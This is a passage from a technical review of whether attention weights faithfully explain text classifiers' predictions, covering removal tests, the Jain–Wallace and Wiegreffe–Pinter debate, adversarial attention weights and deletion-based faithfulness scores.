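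The results for flat models most clearly support Serrano and Smith's suspicion that recurrent encoders spread the signal over many positions. With a GRU, the decision often stayed the same after a large fraction of the positions had been removed, whereas it flipped much sooner with convolutions, which mix in only the two nearest words on either side. The contrast was weaker in the hierarchical models, perhaps because a window of five sentences already covers most of a seven-sentence review.

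Part of the improvement without an encoder is unrelated to the weights, though. Random removals also flipped about three to four times as many decisions as in the GRU models, so the decisions were easier to change in general. Removing the top-weighted sentence flipped 66% to 79% as many decisions as removing the first choice of the product ranking, which is no better than the 69% to 85% with GRUs. Only the longer removal sequences therefore support the claim that weights are more faithful without an encoder.

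Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offer a related explanation for late flips. They measured the average cosine similarity between a text's contextualised vectors and their mean. It was 0.43 to 0.77 in models with an LSTM, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. If all the vectors in a text were the same, any set of weights would produce the same pooled vector, and removing one of the vectors would change nothing.

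When Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep the vectors dissimilar, removing positions in order of attention flipped decisions much sooner. On film reviews, the similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell by only one percentage point. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM's decisions flipped quickly, because the highest weights were on the words of the answer. In paraphrase detection, decisions flipped late, which the researchers attributed to the need to compare whole sentences.

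Even with less mixing, the weights aren't necessarily the best available ranking. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared the same rankings by deleting words from the text itself. In a model that processes every word separately, they had to delete an average of 41% of the words when following the weights, 21% when following the gradient and 17% when following the product. With BERT, the figures were 59%, 52% and 52%. The separate-word result is less favourable to attention than the one from 2019. Deleting a word is equivalent to zeroing its weight when no other vector contains information about it, so the difference must come from the texts or from how the models were trained, not from the method of removal.

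### What the flips leave open

If removing a highly weighted sentence doesn't change a model's decision, the sentence may still have been important. Serrano and Smith give the example of a Yahoo question with several sentences about sport, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. Removing one doesn't change the prediction because the others remain.

The same objection applies to the late flips in flat models. The researchers infer that in many cases the high-weighted words were not the reason for the decision. But those words could have been one of several sufficient reasons, with the same information repeated at other positions. The comparison between rankings is stronger evidence, since redundant information delays a flip under any ranking.

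That comparison uses a narrow definition of importance, as Serrano and Smith acknowledge. A flip requires removing support for the predicted class, while attention might highlight strong evidence for any class. Suppose a five-star review contains one complaint, and the model gives it a high attention weight. The complaint influences the output by lowering the five-star score, but removing it raises that score and so doesn't flip the prediction. Highlighting the complaint may help a reader who wants to know everything the model took into account, but it will mislead one who asks why the model predicted five stars.

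In the hierarchical models, the tests also leave out the word weights, which a HAN heat map displays alongside the sentence weights. These word weights belong to an earlier attention layer. The flat models have word weights in their last layer, but those sum to 1 over a whole document instead of a sentence.

The tests also don't remove a sentence's influence completely, since its neighbours' contextualised vectors still contain some of it. They measure how well a weight predicts the importance of a vector at one position, which Serrano and Smith describe as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet. A weight that passed could still be a poor guide to the original words.

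They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of a model's inputs but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Elsewhere they write, more harshly, that attention as an importance ranking "fails to explain model decisions". The milder version fits their results better, because the top-weighted sentence was usually more important than a random one but often not the most important.

### The same test on patient data

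Researchers still use this procedure, and some reach more favourable conclusions. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, forecast a hospital patient's next vital signs and laboratory values. Their model stores each variable's latest value, the time since it was measured and its recent rate of change. For every forecast, the model computes one set of attention weights over the latest values and another over the rates of change.

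To test the weights, Joshi and Hauskrecht zeroed the three most attended variables in both sets, rescaled the rest and measured the change in the average squared error. They then did the same with the three least attended. On Physionet, which has 37 variables, removing the top three raised the error by 0.0417, while removing the bottom three changed it by about −0.00001. They conclude that the weights "are indeed faithful".

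The model's design partly supports using its attention weights as explanations, because no encoder mixes the variables before the attention layer. The weight on lactate therefore refers to lactate alone. Removing the three most attended variables also has a very large effect compared with the model's normal error on this collection, which is only about 0.0023. Together, these variables clearly matter to the forecasts.

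The other half of the comparison, zeroing the three variables with the lowest weights, adds very little. In one lactate forecast in the paper, the top three variables have 50% of the weight and the top eight have 77%. The bottom three must then have less than 3% combined, and zeroing such a small share can hardly change a forecast, whatever those variables contain. A model whose weights ranked the important variables in the wrong order could produce the same contrast.

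A comparison with random removal would have been a stricter test. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026) includes one for an influenza forecasting model, masking the most attended, the least attended and randomly chosen weeks. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) makes a similar comparison with regions of pictures. Removing the most attended regions lowered the model's confidence about five times as much as removing random ones.

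The attention weights of the 2019 HANs also did better than random removal, but they did worse than the gradient-based rankings. Joshi and Hauskrecht report no alternative ranking, so their result doesn't show whether three other variables would have mattered more. They also measure error against the true values instead of comparing each forecast with the original one, a weakness shared by Lynn and colleagues' test on Facebook messages.

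Zeroing a large share of the weight can also disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the content removed. If the top three variables have half the weight, rescaling doubles the weight of all the others, producing a combination that may never have occurred in training. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) checks for such effects in a language model that reads financial documents by repeating the zero-and-rescale procedure with randomly chosen attention heads and with the wrong passages. Another control, which the paper reports as failed, removed attention from a passage without relevant content. This should have changed little, but it shifted the decision scores for individual firms by up to several units.

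Two other papers from 2026 suggest that highly attended items often work against a model's output, which testing the top three as a group can't reveal. *Warranted Attention* (2026) removes items without rescaling and computes each one's Shapley value, its average effect over all combinations of the other items. Depending on the model, 42% to 54% of the contributions from the five most attended items were negative, meaning that they pushed the model away from the correct answer. Because the contributions are measured against the correct answer, they don't directly test what supported the prediction.

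*CAR-MIL* (2026) studies attentional pooling over separate items, such as the patches of a tissue image. With ordinary attention, removing the most attended items first did not steadily weaken correct predictions. The paper interprets this as a sign that the weights may not reliably identify the evidence. This is a concern for *CVTA* too, because it shows that weights can mislead even when each refers to a single item.

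Results can also differ between datasets. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested a detector of fake speech by blocking the information that attention passes on. With the same attention mechanism, the attention weights correlated with the measured effects at 0.62 in one spoofing scenario and at −0.28, not significantly different from zero, in the other. Joshi and Hauskrecht ran their removal test on only one of their five datasets, and used a different one for their main analysis of which variables the model attends to and whether this makes clinical sense.

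## Different attention weights that give the same prediction

In the restaurant review, the sentence weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gave a score of 0.56 in favour of "service". Weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48 give the same score, because 0.52 × 2.0 − 0.48 × 1.0 is also 0.56. A heat map of the second set would leave the pasta sentence blank and colour "Overpriced" almost as strongly as the waiter sentence. Since both sets give the same prediction, it isn't obvious why a reader should accept either as the reason for it. This argument was central to the 2019 dispute.

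### Why alternatives exist

The three weights must add up to 1, and the weighted projections must add up to 0.56. These two equations leave one direction in which the weights can vary. For example, taking 0.1 from the pasta sentence and giving 0.037 to the waiter sentence and 0.063 to "Overpriced" doesn't change the score. Since no weight can be negative, the pasta sentence can have any weight from 0 to 0.76 and "Overpriced" any weight from 0 to 0.48. Every alternative gives the waiter sentence at least 0.24, because it is the only one with a projection above 0.56.

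With $k$ classes, fixing all the probabilities takes $k$ equations, so the weights on $n$ units can usually vary in $n - k$ independent directions without changing those probabilities. A film review with 14 sentences and ten possible ratings has four such directions, and a history of 620 posts with two classes has 618. An Amazon review with four sentences and five possible ratings has none, so usually only one set of weights gives its exact probabilities.

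Whether the weights are unique therefore depends mostly on the number of units and classes, and it doesn't determine whether they explain anything. In a two-class model, only one set of weights normally produces the score of a two-sentence review, but those weights still leave out the projections.

Brunner and colleagues studied a stricter version of the question for transformers. They call attention weights identifiable if the output of an attention head determines them uniquely. That output is a vector, so alternative weights must reproduce every number in it. BERT's heads work with 64 numbers, and alternatives exist for any text of more than 65 tokens. By the same argument, alternatives exist in a HAN with 100-number vectors when it pools more than 101 units. A film review has too few sentences for that, but a history of 620 posts is long enough. When different weights produce the same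 vector, everything after the pooling step receives the same input, so no one can tell from the prediction which weights the network used.

The proof uses the fact that a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in a free direction can't make any weight negative. But the step may have to be very small, especially when one unit has nearly all the weight. The proof therefore guarantees that alternative weights exist, but they may look the same as the original weights in a heat map.

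As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. Effective and raw weights are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, but beyond that their correlation falls as the text gets longer. With effective attention, the high weights on BERT's separator token in the middle layers largely disappear, which fits the finding that the separator's vectors are short where its weights are high.

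Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that this makes them hard to interpret. Brunner and colleagues suggest that the signs may hold useful information. Either way, effective weights describe the output of one attention head, not the score of a class.

### How Jain and Wallace tested the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) looked for such alternatives in trained models. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Most of their models have a bidirectional LSTM and one attention layer over all the words of a text, and none are hierarchical. For comparison, they trained models with an "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately but still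 pools the results with learned attention weights.

One measure of importance was the gradient for each word, which Jain and Wallace computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, a removal test that deletes one word at a time from the text. They recorded the effect as the total variation distance between the class probabilities before and after:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

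With two classes, this is just the change in the probability of either class.

Jain and Wallace compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the restaurant review, the order of the sentences is pasta, waiter, "Overpriced" by weight and waiter, "Overpriced", pasta by size of contribution. The rankings agree on one of the three pairs, so tau is 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33. The table gives average values of tau for some of Jain and Wallace's collections. Where it gives two numbers, there is one for each class.

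| Collection | Average words | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
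| Anemia (hospital notes) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.37 means that weights and gradients put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A tau of 0.65 means that about 83% of pairs are in the same order.

The averaging encoder was bound to do well on this test. It keeps information about each word only at that word's position, so the word's gradient is nearly its attention weight times the size of its projection. The test therefore compares attention with a product that includes attention. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM's figures are lower because its encoder mixes information from different words.

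### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace next shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, keeping the contextualised vectors fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had a very high weight before shuffling. In one negative film review, the word "waste" stands out in the heat map, and the model gives a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

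Shuffling the attention weights is a cruder test than searching for different weights that give exactly the same prediction. In the restaurant review, the five other ways to assign the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 change the probability of "service" by a median of 0.13. One raises it to 76% and another lowers it to 41%. This review would pass the shuffling test, even though other weights leave its score unchanged. If shuffling barely changes a model's predictions, nearly all of its vectors must lead to the same answer.

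Mohankumar and colleagues confirmed that similar hidden vectors are at least a large part of the reason different attention weights can give the same prediction. Shuffling the attention weights of ordinary LSTMs changed the output little on several datasets, but it changed the output considerably in LSTMs they had trained to keep the vectors dissimilar.

In their last test, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to search, for each text, for several sets of attention weights as far as possible from the original set and from each other. The new weights could change the output by no more than 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this time between two sets of attention weights. It is 0.29 for the two sets in the restaurant example and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets.

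For many texts, the search got close to that maximum. In the review where the original weights highlight "waste", it found weights that highlight "was" and give the same output, 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible. But with an LSTM, the vector at "was" may contain the negative judgement from elsewhere in the sentence. The two sets of weights would then highlight different words but give the classifier much the same information.

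The hospital notes were the clearest exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found no very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these notes identify the disease with high precision, so the model needs to put enough weight on them to predict it. For patients without diabetes, very different weights gave the same prediction. The absence of a condition has no specific location in the text, which may also be why a healthy user's highest-weighted posts do little to explain a "no risk" prediction.

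### Longer clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the tests on patient records averaging 2,600 to 3,900 words. The models predicted readmission to hospital, death within a year, complications after hip or knee surgery, and 25 medical conditions. The average tau between attention weights and gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49 with an LSTM, and between 0.55 and 0.89 with an encoder that processes each word separately. With either encoder, a large majority of predictions stayed the same under alternative weights.

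Attention nevertheless made these models much more accurate. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it. Adding attention to an LSTM raised AUC by 0.08 to 0.13. For death within a year, AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.83, which was only about as high as the 0.82 from a logistic regression on word counts.

Jain and colleagues also constructed alternative attention weights without using an optimiser to search for them. They used the absolute values of the logistic regression coefficients as relevance scores, so a word has the same score wherever it occurs, and converted these scores into attention weights with a softmax. Using these weights in the trained LSTM changed AUC by between −0.05 and +0.02, even though they often differed greatly from the learned weights.

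This alternative seems more troubling than the ones found by search because it follows one simple rule for all patients and highlights words that do predict the outcome. But replacing the learned weights lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that focuses on patients who have the condition, from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions. The learned weights therefore evidently contributed something to performance on this measure.

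### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusions drawn from shuffling and searching. Their main objection is that attention weights aren't free parameters, because the network computes them from the contextualised vectors using a component trained with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights for each text separately. Many sets of weights can unsurprisingly give the same prediction, since a film review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number.

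This makes the search much easier, as the restaurant example shows. A HAN's context vector has 100 numbers, so for a review of three sentences, some other context vector would generally produce almost any three weights. But the model has to use the same vector to weight the sentences of every other review. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) includes a similar condition in its definition of identifiability, which counts alternative weights only if the model's own weight computation could produce them.

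Wiegreffe and Pinter add that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may provide *an* explanation even if others are possible. They ran four experiments on the two-class collections.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained LSTMs whose attention weights were always equal, much like the averaging version of the original HAN. Learning the weights instead raised the F1 score only from 0.960 to 0.964 on AG News (world or business news) and from 0.934 to 0.942 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The gains were larger for diabetes (0.706 to 0.775), anemia (0.899 to 0.938) and IMDB (0.879 to 0.902). They kept SST, where the gain was 0.009, as a borderline case.

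IMDB may belong with the collections they dropped. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) trained each version of a similar model three times on the shorter IMDB reviews. Accuracy averaged 87.4% with equal weights and 87.2% with learned ones.

However, a network trained with attention may depend on it heavily even if another network is equally accurate without it. The baseline shows on which datasets attention isn't necessary, but finding out whether a particular model uses it requires a separate test.

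A network starts training from random numbers, so two runs of the same program give different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds and compared their attention weights. The weights hardly varied on SST, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the alternative attention weights Jain and Wallace found there look less remarkable.

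Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found more variation with ten seeds per model. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between runs, and the diabetes notes were again among the least stable. Explanations from gradients and LIME varied in much the same way. The instability therefore seems to come from the models rather than from attention in particular, since two networks can reach the same answer by different calculations. Each network's attention weights could then accurately describe that network alone.

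Stability doesn't prove that weights are faithful either. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, the fake-speech detector's weights were numerically stable both in the scenario where they matched the measured effects and in the one where they didn't.

If the learned attention weights mark useful words, they should also help a simpler network that processes each word separately, without its context. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such networks with fixed attention weights from different sources. The table compares these networks' F1 scores with those of the LSTMs.

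| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
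| Simple network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four collections, the simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with the weights it learned itself. The simple network with the LSTM's weights even did better than an LSTM with equal weights. This is good evidence that the LSTM's learned weights aren't arbitrary.

This is weaker evidence that the weights explain the LSTM's predictions. The weights can be useful to the simple network whether or not the LSTM depends on them. They could also reveal the LSTM's answer. An LSTM that has already recognised a review as positive might put its weight on the positive words, and the simple network would then only have to recognise that those words are positive. Jacovi and Goldberg give a similar example, in which a selector signals the class through the position of the words it selects.

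**Adversaries trained as whole models.** The bottom row of the table uses weights from a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original LSTM's predictions with different attention weights. Its loss for each text is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the adversary. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. Unlike the search by Jain and Wallace, this produces one model that has to compute its weights for every text by the same procedure.

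The next table shows the most accurate adversaries whose weights had an average divergence of at least 0.4 from the original ones. The figures after the commas are for imitators trained with $\lambda = 0$, a setting that does not reward different weights.

| Collection | F1 of original | F1 of adversary | Average change in probability | Divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015, 0.012 | 0.41, 0.10 |
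| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017, 0.008 | 0.48, 0.06 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036, 0.032 | 0.51, 0.08 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014, 0.011 | 0.41, 0.04 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that alternatives are harder to find this way. In one IMDB review, the search by Jain and Wallace had put all the weight on a single word, while the adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. For the same change in output, the weights also moved much less than in the earlier search. On the diabetes notes, raising the divergence to 0.65 lowered the F1 score to 0.690. And adversarial weights were usually poor guides for the simple network. On SST and IMDB they were far worse than equal weights. (Anemia is the exception, perhaps because the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original there.)

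The results also support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. An imitator never matches the original perfectly, but using very different weights raised the average error in the table by at most 0.009. On IMDB, a more extreme adversary reached a divergence of 0.62, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they say the earlier search considerably exaggerated how easy it is.

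The imitators with $\lambda = 0$, however, were trained only to match the original model's predictions, and their attention weights still came out close to the original's. Training therefore doesn't seem to select arbitrarily among the weights that would give the same predictions.

Adversaries may also be harder to train for other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce alternative weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. As with Amini and Kosseim's adversary, the training may have missed alternatives that exist. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that a developer can train a model so that its attention weights hide inputs it relies on.

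### What each kind of alternative tests

Jain and Wallace keep the original vectors when they search for other weights, so their results are about the original model, but that model would never compute the weights they find. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary computes its own weights, but it also has its own encoder and therefore different vectors. It shows that a network of the same design can make the same predictions with other weights, although the original weights could still describe the original network correctly.

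Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue from the philosophy of science that this difficulty is unavoidable. They hold that a causal explanation requires being able to change the supposed cause while leaving everything else as it was, and that this is impossible for attention inside a deep network. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the weights of a finished forward pass are easy to overwrite. Jain and Wallace did so, as did Serrano and Smith. The argument is more convincing as a warning that overwriting the weights breaks the normal connection between them and the vectors, so the result may not carry over to the model's ordinary behaviour.

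### Whether disagreement with gradients counts against attention

If there is a single true ranking, a low correlation between two rankings shows that at least one of them differs from it, but not which one. Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not a "ground truth" and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

Neely and colleagues measured how closely established explanation methods agree with each other, comparing LIME with four methods that trace the output back through the network. Across five collections and two types of model, the average tau was 0.27 between these methods, excluding pairs of close variants, and 0.17 between these methods and attention. For a small transformer, the other methods agreed less with each other (0.11) than with attention rollout (0.17). If agreement were the standard, at most one of these methods could be any good, and Neely and colleagues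 conclude that agreement shouldn't be used as a test.

The measured agreement also depends on the choice of correlation. Most words in a long text have almost no influence, and Kendall's tau counts a swap between two of them as much as a swap involving the most important word. Mohankumar and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the large values, and found 0.80 between attention weights and gradients for an ordinary LSTM on IMDB. It was only 0.43 on Amazon reviews and 0.19 in detecting paraphrased questions. A reader who looks only at the few words with the largest weights can therefore trust them more on IMDB than a tau of 0.37 suggests, but this does not hold for every dataset.

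Jain and Wallace reasonably answer the complaint about noise. Unimportant words should disturb the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out as much as they disturb comparisons with attention. But on most collections, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. This still doesn't prove that gradients and leave-one-out are right, because both depend on the content of the vectors as well as the weights, which would tend to make them agree.

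The comparison with leave-one-out is more informative because leave-one-out is a removal test. The tau of about 0.30 on IMDB is therefore evidence against using attention to identify what changed the prediction. Removing a single word can understate its importance when other words repeat the same information, but Serrano and Smith's longer removals, which partly avoid this problem, also favoured the gradient-based rankings. In the models they tested, the disagreement therefore seems to count more against attention than against gradients.

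### What an alternative set of weights refutes

If a second set of attention weights gives the same prediction, the prediction did not require the first set. A developer who shows a heat map and says the model would have decided otherwise if it had weighted the words differently is claiming that the prediction did require those weights, which is often false.

The alternative weights don't show that the computed weights played no part in the prediction. With the computed weights, the three restaurant sentences contributed 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10 to the score. With the alternative weights, they would have contributed 0, 1.04 and −0.48. Both sets add up to 0.56, but only the first describes the calculation the model performed.

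How much this concession helps the case for attention depends on what the weights are meant to explain. Alternative weights are irrelevant to where the pooled vector came from. But the computed weights can explain what changed the output only if they make a difference to it, and they make very little difference in a text where nearly all the vectors support the same class. The words may still matter a great deal as a group, as in the Yahoo question with several sentences about sport.

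Wiegreffe and Pinter end up close to this position. They think that neither paper invalidates existing work that uses attention for plausible explanations, but that the alternative weights should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction cautious. In a later summary for general readers, they write that how well the weights work as faithful explanations depends on the task and dataset, and they warn against a general verdict. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support.

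Both papers also measure how far the weights have moved without considering what they have moved to. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden." and the question is where Sandra is. The model puts its weight on the second "garden", and the search moves it to the first without changing the answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the new focus as irrelevant to the question because it is the place John went. Wiegreffe and Pinter find such a shift unsurprising because the word is the same.

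Personal histories contain many such near-copies. In the history where ten similar posts about sleepless nights share 69% of the weight, moving all of that weight to one of them would hardly change the prediction. The divergence between the two sets of weights would be 0.36, larger than in the restaurant example, yet a clinician would see sleeplessness highlighted in both heat maps. It would be much more serious if the 69% could be moved to posts about football without changing the prediction. A test for histories should therefore group similar posts before comparing the weights.

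## Scoring explanations by deleting or keeping parts of the input

Suppose a model estimates a 0.90 probability that a person is at risk of depression, and an explanation ranks the person's posts by importance. Deleting the top fifth of the posts lowers the probability to 0.55, while keeping only that fifth lowers it to 0.80. Researchers commonly turn such changes into scores so they can compare attention with any other way of ranking the input.

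### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two most widely used scores. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the whole input $x$, and $R$ the part that the explanation selects:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

In the example, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Confusingly, a good explanation has high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the selected part.

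Both scores depend on how much of the input the explanation selects, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. If the probability in the example drops by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.55 at these sizes, average comprehensiveness is 0.24. Scoring one prediction takes 11 runs of the model, one on the full input and two at each size. Each run includes the encoder, so a deleted post cannot affect its neighbours' vectors, as it can in Serrano and Smith's tests inside the attention layer.

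DeYoung and colleagues scored several rankings for a model that combines BERT, an LSTM and attentional pooling over the words. The table gives average comprehensiveness, with sufficiency in brackets.

| Collection | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 (0.097) | 0.142 (0.112) | 0.187 (0.093) | 0.058 (0.330) |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 (0.122) | 0.059 (0.136) | 0.212 (0.014) | 0.034 (0.122) |
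| MultiRC (questions about a text) | 0.036 (0.052) | 0.077 (0.064) | 0.213 (−0.079) | 0.029 (0.081) |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.105 (0.583) | 0.180 (0.472) | 0.437 (0.389) | 0.081 (0.487) |

Attention did clearly better than a random order on film reviews, but on FEVER the two were practically the same. On e-SNLI, the most attended words preserved less of the prediction than random words did. LIME had the best scores everywhere, though it has an advantage in this test because it fits its importance values to the model's outputs on texts with words missing. On film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the words people marked as evidence, but it was less faithful by both deletion scores.

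### Running the scores for each level

A hierarchical model needs a separate score for the attention weights at each level. One scores the sentence or post weights by deleting whole sentences or posts. One can score the word weights by ranking every word by the product of its own weight and its sentence's weight, then deleting single words.

The standard percentages (1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%) don't suit short documents. In a film review with 14 sentences, rounding up, the top 1% and the top 5% are both one sentence, and the larger percentages give two, three and seven. In a history of 620 posts, the same percentages give 7, 31, 62, 124 and 310 posts. For short documents, it makes more sense to delete one sentence, then two, then three and so on.

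Length is a bigger problem, and it may also have affected Lynn and colleagues' comparison of high-weight and low-weight messages. Their Facebook messages averaged 22 words. If a model gives high weights to messages of about 100 words, deleting its top 20 removes about 2,000 words, while deleting 20 random messages removes about 440. DeYoung and colleagues also noticed that high comprehensiveness was sensitive to the length of the selected text.

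A fairer comparison is to delete random messages until they also total 2,000 words. But that takes about 90 messages, and in a model that pools messages, the number deleted may matter as well as their length. The best options are to report both comparisons or to draw the random messages from those of similar length.

A single random selection can also score unusually high or low by chance. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty text gives 0.50. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. If 46 of the 50 random pairs preserve less, the explanation's win rate is 92%.

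Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models and four English tasks, keeping the top 20% of tokens and deleting the rest. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the win rate was below 50%, meaning the chosen tokens usually did worse than random ones. Only four of the 18 were attention rankings, and their lowest win rate was 44%, not far from chance. Some gradient rankings were much worse, because they gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

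Such failures may not show up in raw scores. In another experiment, the units were the steps of a language model's written reasoning. For one model sorting news by topic, removing the selected steps gave a high comprehensiveness of 0.96, but the selection beat random steps only 36% of the time, because removing almost any steps had a similar effect.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Language models and classifiers rarely see texts like "gorgeous seductive" in training, so the output may change because the input is odd rather than because evidence was removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect with images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached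 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that the size of the drop depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect. They accept that, for a single trained model, the change to the input caused the drop, since nothing else changed. But they imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words, and someone who explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token that never appeared in training. The model's output for the mask depends largely on its random starting values and the settings its designers chose, and so does the importance assigned to every word.

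Some ways of removing a word disturb a model more than others. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from texts in several ways and compared how accurate BERT and RoBERTa remained. Replacing the tokens with a mask, or stopping the model from attending to them, lowered accuracy least. Deleting them from the text lowered it by up to 4.7 points more, and setting their embeddings to zero by up to 10.5 points more. Averaging over plausible replacement words, which can introduce new evidence, was often more than ten points worse than the best method.

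Whether words are deleted or replaced can reverse the conclusion about attention. Basu and Chakraborty repeated their deletion tests, this time replacing the removed words with random words from other texts. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86% with deletion to 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's attention did better with replacement (92%) than with deletion (71%). Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and changing the method moved the win rate across that threshold in 5 of the 28 attention comparisons. They recommend reporting both results and treating the difference between them as a measure of uncertainty.

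Deleting whole posts is probably less disruptive than deleting words, because each remaining post is still ordinary language and many real users have short histories. This applies more to comprehensiveness, since a history with its top 1% of posts removed looks much like any other. Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked posts, and a history of seven posts, all about despair, may be unlike any in the training data.

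### Retraining after deletion

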